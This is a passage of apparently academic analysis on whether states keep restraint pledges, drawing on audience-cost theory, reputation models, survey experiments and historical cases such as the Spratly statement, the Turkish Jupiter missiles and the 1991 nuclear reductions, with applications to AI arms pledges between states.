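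Chinese attitudes are probably more hawkish than dovish. *China five surveys of the day* (Marginal Revolution, 2018) quotes an abstract that reports this result from five surveys and adds that younger people may be more hawkish than their elders. If the officials who could remove a leader share these views, they are unlikely to remove him for arming after he promised not to.

But a hawkish public ties a leader only loosely to firmness, because it approves of bluster and accepts several excuses for conceding. The leader seems to have more freedom in both directions than the simple version of the asymmetry implies. American demands for restraint might reduce that freedom if they provoke the same hostility as American military threats did in Quek and Johnston's survey. A Chinese leader could then keep a pledge more easily if he appeared to have chosen it himself than if Washington appeared to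 have forced it on him.

Breaking a pledge might also hurt a Chinese leader politically. Chinese governments often present restraint as a national principle. Beijing has said since 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons, and it teaches its citizens that China, unlike the Western powers, does not seek hegemony. A leader who openly broke such a promise would contradict both his own words and what the party has taught about the country.

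Li and Chen's survey gives this argument some support. Of the 256 people who disapproved of the abandoned peacekeeping mission and gave a usable reason, 62% mentioned China's international reputation and credibility. At the end of the survey, 78% of respondents said national reputation was very important and that countries must honour their commitments, while 17% said it depended on the situation and 5% put national interests first. However, people readily endorse honesty in the abstract, and these respondents had just read about a humanitarian mission. They might have answered differently about a promise that prevented China from matching an American weapon.

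The success of "peaceful identity" in Quek and Johnston's survey is also only partial evidence. It suggests that a leader can use the principle to justify holding back, which helps a sincere government keep its pledge. It does not show that citizens would punish an insincere government for abandoning the principle, particularly if that government claimed China had to arm to keep the peace.

Han and Fu's *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In* describes an experiment in which Chinese respondents read about territorial disputes where the government either fails to carry out a threat or escalates after pledging restraint. Han and Fu expect both to provoke disapproval, but their conference abstract gives no results. They also test two excuses for escalating that blame outsiders, "foreign entanglement" and "betrayal of trust", both drawn from Chinese diplomatic language.

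### Xi's statement on the Spratly Islands

On 25 September 2015 Xi Jinping spoke beside President Obama in the White House Rose Garden about the artificial islands China was building in the Spratlys, a disputed group in the South China Sea. He said through an interpreter that the construction did not target any country and that "China does not intend to pursue militarization". He also said that the islands in the South China Sea had been Chinese territory since ancient times and that China had the right to uphold its sovereignty over them.

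Xi's sentence about militarisation described an intention, though American officials treated it as a pledge. He did not define militarisation or list any prohibited weapons, so the sentence set no limit on what China could install. China was already building a runway long enough for military aircraft on one of the islands.

In December 2016 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, part of a Washington think tank, published satellite images that appeared to show anti-aircraft guns on all seven of China's Spratly outposts. In May 2018 the American broadcaster CNBC reported, citing US intelligence, that China had placed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on three of them. Admiral John Aquilino, then the US commander in the region, said in 2022 that China had fully militarised at least three islands.

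Beijing never withdrew Xi's statement. Its foreign ministry said that a country could build necessary defences on its own territory, and that this had nothing to do with militarisation. In December 2016 the defence ministry compared the defences to a slingshot that someone might get ready when a neighbour was swaggering at the front door. Chinese citizens could read that response on the ministry's website. It is much less clear how many had noticed the original promise, which Xi made abroad in a single clause.

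Xi suffered no visible penalty at home. China abolished presidential term limits in March 2018, during the military build-up in the South China Sea, and he began a third term as party leader in 2022. The clearest penalty came from the United States, which withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise in 2018, citing the continued militarisation of the area.

The case is consistent with the asymmetry, but it does not show that Chinese citizens heard a promise, saw Xi break it and approved. Many may never have heard it. Others may have accepted the ministries' definition, and if any objected, censorship would have hidden much of their criticism. Beijing reinterpreted the sentence instead of disowning it, which suggests that an open contradiction would have been embarrassing, though perhaps more in front of foreign governments than the public.

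Washington could still have learned something from the wording of the 2015 statement. A government willing to be bound could have named the weapons it would keep off the islands, because satellites would have shown whether it complied. Xi avoided any such detail, which made the statement easier for an insincere government to issue. A promise to keep AI "under human control" leaves similar room for reinterpretation.

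### Elite politics under Xi

Weeks's data end in 1999, when China was clearly a single-party state in her classification. She used a coding scheme based partly on whether the leader personally controls the security apparatus and whether access to high office depends on his favour. China has since moved closer to personal rule on these criteria. The political scientist Susan Shirk argued in *The Return to Personalistic Rule* (2018) that Xi had reversed decades of collective leadership. In October 2025 the party announced that it had expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces.

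If China is now a personalist regime, it has moved from the top row of Weeks's table to the bottom one, where targets resisted threats almost twice as often. No one has made a comparable estimate for promises of restraint, but the mechanism is the same. Officials who fear arrest will not join colleagues in punishing a leader for breaking a pledge, and foreign governments that see the arrests will not expect them to.

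The historian Joseph Torigian argued in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022) that the power struggles after Stalin and Mao were decided by personal prestige, compromising material and control of the military and security services, much more than by votes or formal rules. If he is right, officials in Leninist parties always had less power to hold a leader to his word than Weeks's account of Khrushchev implies, and Xi's rule is less of a break with the past.

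Troitskiy (2026), in *Offsetting Audience Costs*, found on the other hand that even Vladimir Putin had to bargain with domestic actors before and during the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, to limit defections and settle who would answer for risky decisions. A personalist leader may therefore still need his elites. But Troitskiy argues that this bargaining partly offsets the audience costs that arise if the war falters, since actors who have accepted some responsibility are badly placed to punish the leader. A leader who consulted his generals before breaking a restraint pledge would gain similar protection.

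Foreign observers may not draw these distinctions. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) found that Americans expected a dictator who made an empty threat to face about as much disapproval at home as an elected leader would. Specialists who advise governments presumably look more closely at who could remove the leader.

Personal rule may make China's conduct easier for a rival to predict in one respect. Patell and Guest's type shift problem, in which a state's aims change after it makes a pledge, is less acute while the same man stays in charge. A promise Xi sincerely meant might be a fair guide to Chinese policy for as long as he rules, even if nobody in Beijing could make him keep it. But Xi turned 73 in June 2026, and his promise would be much weaker evidence of what his successor would do.

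## Reputation for honesty among foreign observers

Foreign governments can punish a broken pledge by refusing to believe the next one, even if the citizens of the state that broke it have no way to punish their leader. The political scientist Anne Sartori built a theory of diplomacy on this penalty, first in *The Might of the Pen* (2002) and then in a book, *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005). She treats diplomacy as cheap talk, but in her theory states face each other repeatedly, in disputes that matter to them to different degrees. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate in the near future and is less likely to get what it wants, so states usually tell the truth.

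### Honesty over small issues

An honest state sometimes has to give way. If it admits that it cares little about an island, it may lose the island when a bluff would have saved it. In return, others believe the state when it says it would fight for something else. Sartori calls this a "trade" of issues over time, in which states get their way more often on the issues they value most and concede more often on the rest. Trager's threatener made a similar trade between two issues in a single crisis.

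Suppose half of A's disputes with B are over major issues, worth 10 to A, and half are over minor ones, worth 2. A would fight for a major issue but never for a minor one, and fighting for a major issue is worth 4 to it. B cannot tell which kind of issue A faces. While B trusts A, it gives way three-quarters of the time when A calls an issue major. The other quarter of the time, it holds firm because it cares too much to yield. If B stops trusting A, it always holds firm, and A has to fight for every major issue.

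A bluff over a minor issue has a 75% chance of winning something worth 2, so it brings A 1.5 on average. It also has a 25% chance of failing, in which case A backs down and B learns that A lied. Losing B's trust would lower the average value of a major dispute to A from 8.5 to 4. Since only half of disputes are major, trust is worth 2.25 per dispute. A tells the truth if:

g < d × V

This is the condition for tied hands again, with g as the gain from lying and d as the chance of detection, except that the penalty for exposure is now V, the future value of being believed. If A gives each dispute 10% less weight than the one before it, V depends on how long B would stay suspicious:

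| B would distrust A for | V | d × V | A's better course over a minor issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next three disputes | 5.5 | 1.4 | Bluff |
| The next four disputes | 7.0 | 1.7 | Tell the truth |
| All later disputes | 20.3 | 5.1 | Tell the truth |

A's statements are still costless, but they carry information because A would rather lose on a minor issue than be disbelieved on a major one.

Sartori uses China's attempt to deter the United States in 1950, during the Korean War, to show how bluffing can hurt a state's diplomacy. American officials dismissed the Chinese warnings as bluffs, and the two countries ended up fighting.

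A state that intends to arm and declines to promise restraint is doing the equivalent of conceding a minor issue. By this reasoning, Trump's refusal to promise a slowdown in AI should make a later American promise on another subject slightly more believable, because he could easily have made a false promise and didn't.

But the theory fits restraint pledges less well than threats. Breaches of restraint pledges are harder to detect, and the temptation to lie is usually greatest when the stakes are highest. In the disputes Sartori describes, by contrast, states are tempted to lie about small issues but have no need to lie about large ones, because they really would fight over them.

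A record of kept promises is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. Suppose d × V is 5. A will keep its promises when it would gain 1, 2 or 4 by breaking them, but it will break a promise when it would gain 20. B can infer from the three kept promises only that A resists small temptations.

### Whether the record belongs to the leader or the country

Guisinger and Smith (2002), in *Honest Threats*, also argue that leaders keep their word so that others will believe them in later crises. If the reputation belongs to the country, they argue, a leader's lie also damages the credibility of later leaders, and citizens cannot repair it by dismissing the liar. If it belongs to the leader, a successor starts with a clean record. Citizens then have a reason to remove a leader whom foreigners have caught bluffing, because doing so restores the country's credibility.

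Leaders have more reason to be honest in the second case, since they may lose their jobs for lying. Guisinger and Smith conclude that diplomacy works better when leaders are accountable at home. Voters only have to want a leader whom other countries will believe. They don't have to be angry about the lie itself, as they were in the survey experiments on audience costs.

If the Spratly statement counts against Xi personally, it weakens any promise he makes about AI until he leaves office, and his successor could start afresh. If it counts against China, it will weaken the successor's promises too. Chinese citizens could not easily remove Xi in either case, so Guisinger and Smith's extra reason for honesty, the risk of being removed from office, hardly applies to him. That risk also matters less to an American president in his last term, who has less time in office to lose.

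Secret breaches are easier to detect when a reputation for honesty belongs to the leader rather than the country. A new leader could then reveal, without losing credibility, that a predecessor had secretly automated the country's weapons. But the predecessor would have left office by then and might not care about being exposed.

### The dispute over whether reputation matters

All of this assumes that governments remember what their rivals did and draw conclusions from it. Sartori tested her theory with statistics on international disputes. If honesty matters, a challenger should be less willing to escalate against a defender with an honest record, because it takes the defender's threats seriously. She also examined whether the defender's reputation and the military balance affected states' decisions to begin a militarised dispute or to attempt deterrence. She presents the results as evidence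 that honesty matters.

Researchers cannot assign reputations to states at random, so the effect of a reputation for bluffing is hard to isolate. A state that often bluffs may also be weak or lack allies, and rivals might challenge it for those reasons whatever they thought of its honesty. Successful bluffs are also hard to identify in the record, because a bluff that nobody calls looks like an honest threat. This problem would be worse for restraint pledges, since every undetected breach would count as a promise kept.

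Two political scientists have argued that past behaviour matters much less than leaders think. Mercer (1996), in *Reputation and International Politics*, compared the predictions of deterrence theory and social psychology across a series of crises before the First World War. He concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. He argued that observers tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they like to circumstances. Daryl Press (2005) argued that leaders in a crisis judge an adversary's threats by its present power and interests rather than its record of keeping its word.

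Mercer was writing about resolve, but his reasoning also implies that a state could lose a reputation for honesty with a rival but could hardly earn one. If the state breaks a promise, the rival will conclude that it is dishonest, but if it keeps one, the rival will conclude that it had no opportunity to cheat or nothing to gain by cheating. The rival need not be irrational, because under Bayes' rule, a kept promise is weak evidence of honesty if most insincere states would have kept it too.

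Someone can doubt that states acquire reputations for resolve and still accept that they acquire reputations for honesty. A state that openly gives up a minor issue may seem less resolute, but in Sartori's theory it also seems more honest. Press's objection is harder to answer, because a state's record will make little difference if observers judge its pledge by what it could gain from breaking it now.

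The sceptics mostly studied how leaders behaved once a crisis had begun. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), which Yarhi-Milo wrote with Alex Weisiger, argues that this approach misses the effect of reputation on whether disputes start. In their statistical tests, a state's past actions were closely connected to whether others later started disputes with it, even when circumstances had changed. They add that reputation is not all-important.

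War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth* explains why timing might matter. Before a crisis, leaders have little direct evidence of how a rival would respond, so they look at what it did elsewhere. Once a crisis begins, they can watch its diplomacy and military preparations instead. Saddam Hussein, for example, took the American withdrawals from Lebanon and Somalia, among other episodes, as signs that the United States would not accept the casualties needed to overthrow him. He was wrong, which shows that a reputation can influence a rival while misleading it.

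States make most restraint pledges in peacetime, when direct evidence is scarce, so a rival should rely on the pledger's record more than it would in a crisis, though that record may be out of date. In *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (2016), Sartori found that states do not acquire useful reputations for resolve when their willingness to fight is very likely to change between disputes. A smaller chance of change can encourage states to build a reputation for later use, when they may be less willing to fight. AI could change a state's temptation to cheat within a few years, and its conduct under an older arms agreement would then be weak evidence of its conduct now.

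### What observers believe after a broken promise

Researchers have begun to directly test the effects of a reputation for keeping promises of peace. In a survey experiment published in 2021, Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro asked Americans about the dispute between China and Japan over the Senkaku or Diaoyu islands. In the survey's scenario, China made a threat and promised peace if the United States conceded. Respondents who learned that China had violated commitments in a different dispute rated this promise about 0.3 points less credible on a five-point scale. The researchers found no reliable sign that the effect depended on a country's power.

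Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, notes that when China broke its commitments in the experiment above, it also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression. His own experiment kept the behaviour the same and changed only what respondents knew about earlier promises. In May 2024 he asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s, citing a threat from the other. Half then read that the build-up could be viewed as a breach of an earlier commitment, to a "peaceful rise" for China or to military restraint for Japan. Everyone rated how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments, from 1 (very unlikely) to 4 (very likely).

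| | No mention of the earlier commitment | Told that the build-up could be a breach |
|---|---|---|
| China, average rating | 2.10 | 1.71 |
| China, share likely to believe it | 31% | 13% |
| Japan, average rating | 3.07 | 2.91 |
| Japan, share likely to believe it | 84% | 79% |

The average fell by about 0.40 points for China and 0.16 for Japan. By chance, the China groups differed in how favourably they had viewed China beforehand. After adjusting for this and other characteristics, Takei estimated China's loss at 0.34 points.

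He expected the difference between the countries because observers may excuse an ally, particularly when its build-up adds to their security. His result also fits Mercer's account of how people judge behaviour they dislike. But China and Japan differ in many ways besides being America's rival and ally, and their promises also differed. The experiment included no country that kept its promise, so it cannot show whether a rival can earn trust.

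Other conditions made an effect harder to find. There was no crisis, the United States was an outside observer, and the supposed breach was vague. But the survey suggested to respondents that a promise had been broken, so they did not have to work that out themselves. When Takei later asked whether the scenario had mentioned that the Chinese government was committed to its peaceful rise, only 17% of those who had read about this commitment answered correctly, compared with 49% to 58% in the other groups. Some respondents were unsure whether "committed" referred to the past or the present. The estimates were similar among those who answered correctly, but only 65 of them were in the group that had read about China's commitment.

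Learning of the broken commitment did little damage to either government's reputation on the other measures. It lowered trust in the Chinese government by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and trust in the Japanese government by 0.14. It had no detectable effect on whether respondents wanted the United States to work with either government. The damage was not reliably larger for China than for Japan on any of these measures.

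In the inequality, V is large only if disbelief leads others to withhold something A wants. If Americans stop believing China but remain just as willing to work with it, China loses less than the fall in its ratings suggests. Once only 13% of a public expects to believe a state's promises, breaking another one can do little more damage to its reputation with that public.

An observer might also trust A because it expects A's own public to punish a lie. Takei and colleagues tested whether foreigners notice this penalty. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans about a country whose leader, in 2035, either threatened to remove an American military base from a neighbouring country or made no threat. In either case, the leader then took no action. Respondents estimated that the leader's approval at home would be 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat than after no threat.

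Respondents expected a drop of 27.1 points for an elected leader and 30.0 for a dictator. This small difference could easily be due to chance, though the groups were too small to rule out a larger penalty in democracies. Because of the threat, the share of respondents who expected an attack rose 22 points for a democracy and 24 for a dictatorship, but they may have believed the threat for reasons other than domestic politics.

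These respondents had little to go on beyond a short description. Leaders deciding how to treat a rival also have advisers, intelligence and strong opinions formed over years. Takei and colleagues cite Yarhi-Milo's 2014 finding that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on signals from adversaries. A president who already thinks Beijing always lies, for example, would hardly trust it less after another broken promise. The surveys are therefore better evidence that a broken promise can damage a state's reputation with the public than that it will change a rival government's policy.

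### When cheating offers a lasting advantage

In the examples so far, a lie brings A one gain, while the loss of trust may last for years, so a more patient A has more reason to be honest. Suppose being believed is worth 1 a year to A, and A gives each year 10% less weight than the one before. If A were never believed again from next year on, it would lose 9. If it gave each year only 1% less weight, it would lose 99. In *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) ask whether reputation can replace legal commitment for an institution that makes regular public announcements. They note that earlier results imply it can if the institution is almost perfectly patient.

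A permanent advantage from AI would remove the benefit of patience. Suppose that breaking its pledge would give A a lead worth w a year forever, starting next year, and that being believed is worth v a year. A more patient A cares more about future trust, but it also cares more about the future lead. The two effects cancel out, and A keeps its pledge only if:

w < d × v

If w is 3, v is 1 and B has an even chance of discovering the breach, A will cheat however patient it is. If the lead would last only two years, A's choice depends on its patience. If A gives each year 10% less weight than the year before, it would gain 5.1 by cheating and expect to lose 4.5, so it would cheat. If A gives each year only 5% less weight, it would gain 5.6 and expect to lose 9.5, so it would keep its word.

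Patell and Guest's power shift problem makes honesty less likely still, because v itself may shrink once A has its lead.

A possible breakthrough can weaken pledges long before it happens. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that one state gains a permanent lead, after which trust between them has no value. If A already gives each year 10% less weight than the year before, the future value of being believed falls from 9 to about 2.6. With an even chance of detection, the expected penalty for a lie falls from 4.5 to 1.3. A would now break a promise for a gain of 3, even if that promise had nothing to do with AI.

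These decisions depend on what A expects, whether or not A is right. A government that wrongly believes AI will give it permanent dominance has the same reason to cheat as one that is correct. If B thinks A holds this belief, B should give A's past honesty less weight, and A cannot easily change B's mind by denying it.

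## Crisis archives and dispute statistics

The historical record is a biased guide to the penalty for breaking a commitment, because leaders who expect a heavy penalty try to avoid it. This bias led other researchers to turn to surveys. *Looking for Audience Costs* (Schultz 2001) examines how far it can mislead researchers.

Say that a bluff succeeds half the time and brings the leader 6 when it does. When it fails, the leader loses K at home. Bluffing is then worthwhile only if K is below 6. If K is spread evenly between 0 and 20 in democracies and between 0 and 8 in autocracies, a researcher who collected every failed bluff would find this:

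| | True average of K | Leaders who bluff | Average K in the failed bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Autocracies | 4 | 75% | 3 |

Schultz used a formal model and simulations to show that direct tests of audience costs tend to lead researchers to conclude, wrongly, that the costs are small and that elections do not affect them.

Records of restraint pledges should have the same bias, so most known breaches should be ones that leaders expected to get away with. Xi's statement on the Spratlys may be such a case. If so, the lack of any visible penalty at home is weak evidence of what would happen to a Chinese leader who openly broke a clear promise.

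Schultz's argument explains why evidence of audience costs is scarce, but it does not show that they are large, because the evidence would also be scarce if audiences never punished leaders. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, add that a threat can tie a leader's hands only if the leader risks punishment, and that leaders sometimes fail to carry out threats, with consequences that historians can examine.

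In *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, Shuhei Kurizaki and Taehee Whang tried to correct for the bias that arises because leaders avoid incurring audience costs. They assumed that leaders play a particular crisis game and estimated the audience costs, including avoided ones, that would best explain the recorded choices. They found such costs in many kinds of regime and larger ones in democracies, sometimes large enough to make leaders prefer war to a concession. The estimates are reliable only if the assumed game describes real crises well.

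### Whether democratic threats work better

Other researchers looked for the effects of audience costs instead of the costs themselves. If voters make a democracy's threats credible, its targets should resist less. Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, list several studies that seemed to confirm this. In these studies, democratic leaders backed down less often than others and met less resistance when they started disputes.

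Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, re-examined the data behind such findings and found few threats of any kind, let alone successful democratic ones. The standard datasets record militarised disputes and crises, which need not involve threats. A coastguard that seizes a foreign trawler, for example, may start a militarised dispute without demanding anything. If the trawler's government only protests, the dispute is recorded as one in which the target did not respond with force, and researchers had been counting such cases as evidence that a threat was credible. In other cases a state got what it wanted by fighting, which means that any threat it made had failed.

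Downes and Sechser then used a list of 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour and threatened force. In these cases, democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states. The objection also applies to Weeks's estimates for autocracies, since she too measured whether the target responded with military action. Sartori's tests of honesty use similar dispute data.

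Selection also weakens the new result. Takei and colleagues point out that a state facing an opponent with high audience costs should be more likely to concede before a crisis begins. A list of explicit threats would then omit a democracy's easiest successes and keep the stubborn targets. This makes the finding of no democratic advantage less conclusive, but it isn't evidence that such an advantage exists.

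Democracies may also differ too much to be compared as a single group. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* argues against using a country's democracy score as a stand-in for its audience costs. Potter and Baum studied 35 years of military disputes and found that voters need both widespread, effective media and a robust opposition to learn of a leader's foreign policy blunders. Both would matter at least as much for a restraint pledge, because journalists and opposition legislators are among the few people who might uncover a secret breach.

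*Strength in Signals* (Post 2014), a master's thesis, found that targets complied more often when a show of force included something that tied the threatener's hands, while larger sunk costs made no difference. But mobilising troops also shifts the balance of power towards the side that mobilises, and Post and Sechser treat this as a rival explanation for why such moves work. Withdrawing weapons to support a promise of restraint shifts the balance the other way, so if the promise persuades the rival, greater strength cannot be the reason.

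### Looking for audience costs in the archives

Statistics can show at most that some regimes do better in crises. To see whether audience costs were the reason, Snyder and Borghard read the histories of individual crises after 1945. They started with a standard list of crises, 54 of which involved the United States, and sorted them by how clear the threat was. They then picked the cases that should have been most likely to support the theory, either because a democracy had issued a clear ultimatum or because its domestic politics seemed to fit the theory.

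Ideally they wanted a public that had opposed using force before the threat and then punished its leader for not carrying the threat out. Such a public could only be objecting to the broken commitment. They found no clear case of this. Their four main cases were these:

| Crisis | What the leader did | How the public reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1956 | Britain and France gave Egypt an ultimatum, attacked briefly and withdrew | Hardly any punishment |
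| Sino-Indian War, 1962 | India's Nehru took an unyielding public position on the border and kept to it | Already saw China as an aggressor |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Kennedy warned against missiles in Cuba, then demanded their removal | Was hawkish before he said anything |
| Iran hostages, 1979–81 | President Carter hinted at force, and a rescue attempt failed | Punished him for weakness and incompetence |

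Suez is the most damaging case for the theory because the ultimatum was unambiguous. In September 1956, 49% of British respondents opposed sending Egypt an ultimatum and 34% supported it. After the ceasefire, 53% agreed with Prime Minister Anthony Eden's handling of the situation. The opposition attacked him for using force and misleading Parliament, not for stopping. Eden resigned in January 1957 on health grounds, and his party increased its majority at the next election.

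The Iranian case is harder to interpret. By early April 1980, 77% of Americans thought it had been a big mistake not to give Iran an ultimatum in the first 72 hours. Carter made his most explicit threat only after that, so he was following the public's anger. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that his actions had failed to match his threats, but they concede that no pollster asked that exact question.

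The Cuban missile crisis does show a trace of audience costs. In a recorded meeting on 16 October, Kennedy told his advisers that doing nothing was riskier because he had said the United States would not accept missiles in Cuba. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought a blockade would satisfy the pledge because the administration had promised only to "act". Khrushchev seems to have paid little attention to such pressures on Kennedy. He went ahead even though his foreign minister had warned him that missiles in Cuba would cause a political explosion in America.

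Snyder and Borghard conclude that audience costs matter a little, and mainly when a hawkish public has already pushed the leader into making the threat. Leaders usually leave themselves loopholes, and voters care more about the policy than about consistency. The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012. He examined about a dozen great-power crises that each involved at least one democracy and ended without war, asking whether leaders had deliberately committed themselves in public and whether their opponents had noticed. He found little evidence that audience costs had been decisive in any of them.

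Gartzke and Lupu doubt that documents could settle the matter. A leader who planned to exploit public anger would have good reason not to write the plan down, because the public might not react as planned if it found out. Other leaders may sense the danger of going back on their word without analysing it. Slantchev replied to Trachtenberg that the theory does not predict which regimes can generate larger audience costs, so evidence on that point does not count against it. Fearon did assume that democracies have stronger domestic audiences, but Gartzke and Lupu agree that the mechanism could work without that assumption.

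A lack of documents is more informative if audience costs would often leave a trace. Suppose they would leave one in 30% of the crises where they mattered. Finding no trace in one crisis would then lower a 50% probability that they mattered there to only 41%. Finding none in twelve crises is stronger evidence, because it would happen only 14% of the time if audience costs mattered in half of all crises. Someone who had thought it equally likely that they matter in half of crises and that they never matter should now give the first theory a probability of about 12%. But if leaders almost never write such thoughts down, finding nothing in twelve crises is barely more informative than finding nothing in one.

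Snyder and Borghard studied only threats and took no position on promises. Their finding that voters care more about the policy itself than about whether leaders are consistent fits the survey evidence on hawks and doves. Their finding that governments leave loopholes in their threats probably also applies to pledges of restraint, since governments have the same reasons to avoid a firm commitment not to fight.

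### Private words

Baum (2004) argues in *Going Private* that when the strategic stakes are modest, American presidents tend to prefer handling a crisis out of public view, even though publicity could make them more credible to the adversary.

Private messages can still change a rival's mind. In the autumn of 1876, Tsar Alexander II wanted to know whether Germany would stay neutral if Russia fought Austria-Hungary. Germany answered privately and would not commit itself. As Trager observes, this answer did not put German leaders' reputation at risk at home, and it was too vague to put it at much risk abroad. The Russians nevertheless concluded that Germany would not let Austria-Hungary be crushed. They reached an agreement with Austria-Hungary before going to war with the Ottoman Empire the following year.

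Germany's refusal to promise neutrality was believable because it risked driving Russia towards Germany's enemies. Germany could have avoided that risk, at least for a time, by giving the assurance Russia had asked for, so Russia learned something from the refusal. A promise would have been weaker evidence, because a German government that had not made up its mind could have given it just to keep Russia friendly.

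Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min compared public and private messages on a much larger scale in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2019). They digitised more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963 and used statistical learning to measure how much resolve Soviet statements expressed and how much the White House perceived. Soviet actions influenced the White House most, followed by private statements and then public ones. Public statements were noisier because Soviet leaders were also addressing their allies and their own citizens, so American officials had to guess which remarks were meant for them.

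The study is hard to reconcile with the view that only costly signals carry information, since the private messages were costless and created no audience costs. But it covers only one government's perceptions of resolve in one crisis. American officials who believed a private warning about Berlin might not have believed a private promise to leave the city alone. The Berlin documents also cannot show whether private assurances last.

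### The promise to remove missiles from Turkey

Kennedy made such an assurance during the Cuban missile crisis. On the evening of 27 October 1962 his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey within four or five months. The promise had to stay secret because the president, though willing to give up the missiles, feared that a visible trade would make America look like an unreliable protector. His promise not to invade Cuba carried no such risk with the allies, and he made it publicly.

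Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw his missiles from Cuba. The secret promise's role in his decision is uncertain. By the time Dobrynin's report arrived, according to the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, Khrushchev had already told his colleagues that they would have to retreat. The promise may have made the decision easier to accept without causing it.

The United States kept its secret promise to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and the last ones left in April 1963. Pressure from voters cannot explain this, since they did not know about the promise and McNamara told Congress that there had been no deal. The United States had little to gain from cheating because the missiles were obsolete and submarines could take over their role. The promise also named a weapon, a place and a rough date, so Soviet intelligence could easily check whether it was kept.

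Moscow may also have had some leverage over the Kennedys. Khrushchev tried to put the bargain in writing, but Robert Kennedy returned the letter and told Dobrynin that such a document might surface one day and ruin his career. The Americans had also warned that they would cancel the promise if the Soviets disclosed it. This discouraged a leak while the promise still stood, but if the missiles had stayed in Turkey, the Soviets would have had no reason to heed the warning and could have published what they knew.

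### What Gorbachev was told about NATO

On 9 February 1990 US Secretary of State James Baker asked the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, whether he would prefer a united Germany outside NATO, or one inside it with an assurance that the alliance's jurisdiction would not move "one inch" east. Gorbachev said any extension of NATO's zone was unacceptable, and Baker agreed. The West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, gave a similar assurance the next day, and Gorbachev told him the Germans could decide for themselves whether to unite.

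The assurance accurately described American thinking for about two weeks. By the end of the month President George H. W. Bush and Kohl had agreed that all of Germany would be in NATO, with a special military status for the east. The treaty of September 1990 barred foreign troops and nuclear weapons from the former East Germany and did not mention any country beyond it. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999.

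Scholars still disagree about whether NATO's expansion broke a promise. Mark Kramer argued in 2009 that the talks concerned only Germany and that nobody gave a pledge about Eastern Europe. Joshua Shifrinson replied in 2016 that American officials had repeatedly led Moscow to expect that NATO would not expand, though they never wrote it down. Both sides can quote Gorbachev, who said in 2014 that the leaders had not discussed NATO expansion at all in those years, but also that expansion violated the spirit of the assurances he had received.

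It is hard to say how the words affected Soviet decisions. Gorbachev made his main concession on German unity within a day of hearing them, but East Germany was collapsing and he badly needed West German money. If he relied on them, he relied on what a few officials said they intended at the time. Their intentions changed within weeks, so Patell and Guest's type shift problem can evidently arise without a change of government. A later administration also faced new applicants for NATO membership.

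The written limits on East Germany were specific, and NATO has been able to observe them without giving up much that it wanted. The spoken assurance had no agreed scope, so Washington could believe it had kept every promise while Moscow believed it had been betrayed. Both the Jupiter promise and Baker's assurance were informal, so informality does not explain well why they turned out differently. The Jupiter promise covered missiles that the United States hardly valued and could remove in months, whereas Baker's assurance, on the Russian reading, would have kept half a continent out of NATO indefinitely.

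The penalty also came when it could not affect the decision. Russian leaders protested in the 1990s, when Russia was weak, and made the supposed betrayal a central grievance once the country had recovered, long after Bush and Baker had left office.

### The nuclear reductions of 1991

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range nuclear missiles from abroad and destroy them. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines and take its strategic bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do likewise but did not make the American cuts depend on it. Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, added to them in January 1992. These pledges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, involved no treaty or inspectors.

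Action followed the two speeches quickly. The bombers stood down within a day, and the last American nuclear weapons left South Korea before the end of the year. By May 1992 Russia had brought the Soviet tactical warheads in the other republics back to its own territory. Katagiri and Min found that actions influenced the White House more than words did, which might suggest that the speeches themselves mattered little.

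The timing suggests that Gorbachev was responding mainly to Bush's statement of what he would do. Gorbachev answered after eight days, when the United States had moved few of its warheads. He had seen the bombers stand down, but crews could have put them back on alert almost as quickly. Soviet intelligence also learned from the speech what to look for. Without it, analysts who saw convoys leaving an American depot in Germany could not have known whether the warheads were going home for good or moving somewhere else.

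Soviet leaders had little reason to doubt Bush's announcement. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July, so American shells and short-range missiles based in Germany could now reach mostly countries that were no longer enemies, and the American army lost little by giving them up. After the failed coup against Gorbachev in August, both governments also feared that Soviet warheads might fall into the wrong hands. Since each government already had reasons to get rid of these weapons, the announcement mainly helped them coordinate. It let Gorbachev act in step with the Americans, which was easier to defend to his generals than giving up the weapons alone.

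Outsiders had to rely more on the pledges themselves where they could not observe the cuts. Yeltsin promised to eliminate a third of Russia's sea-based tactical warheads and half of those for air-defence missiles and tactical aircraft, but Russia did not publish the totals. Like the Marshall Plan allotments that Schelling criticised, the cuts had no baseline, so an outsider could not tell whether Russia had made them. In 2004 a senior American official said there was considerable concern that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the initiatives had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations.

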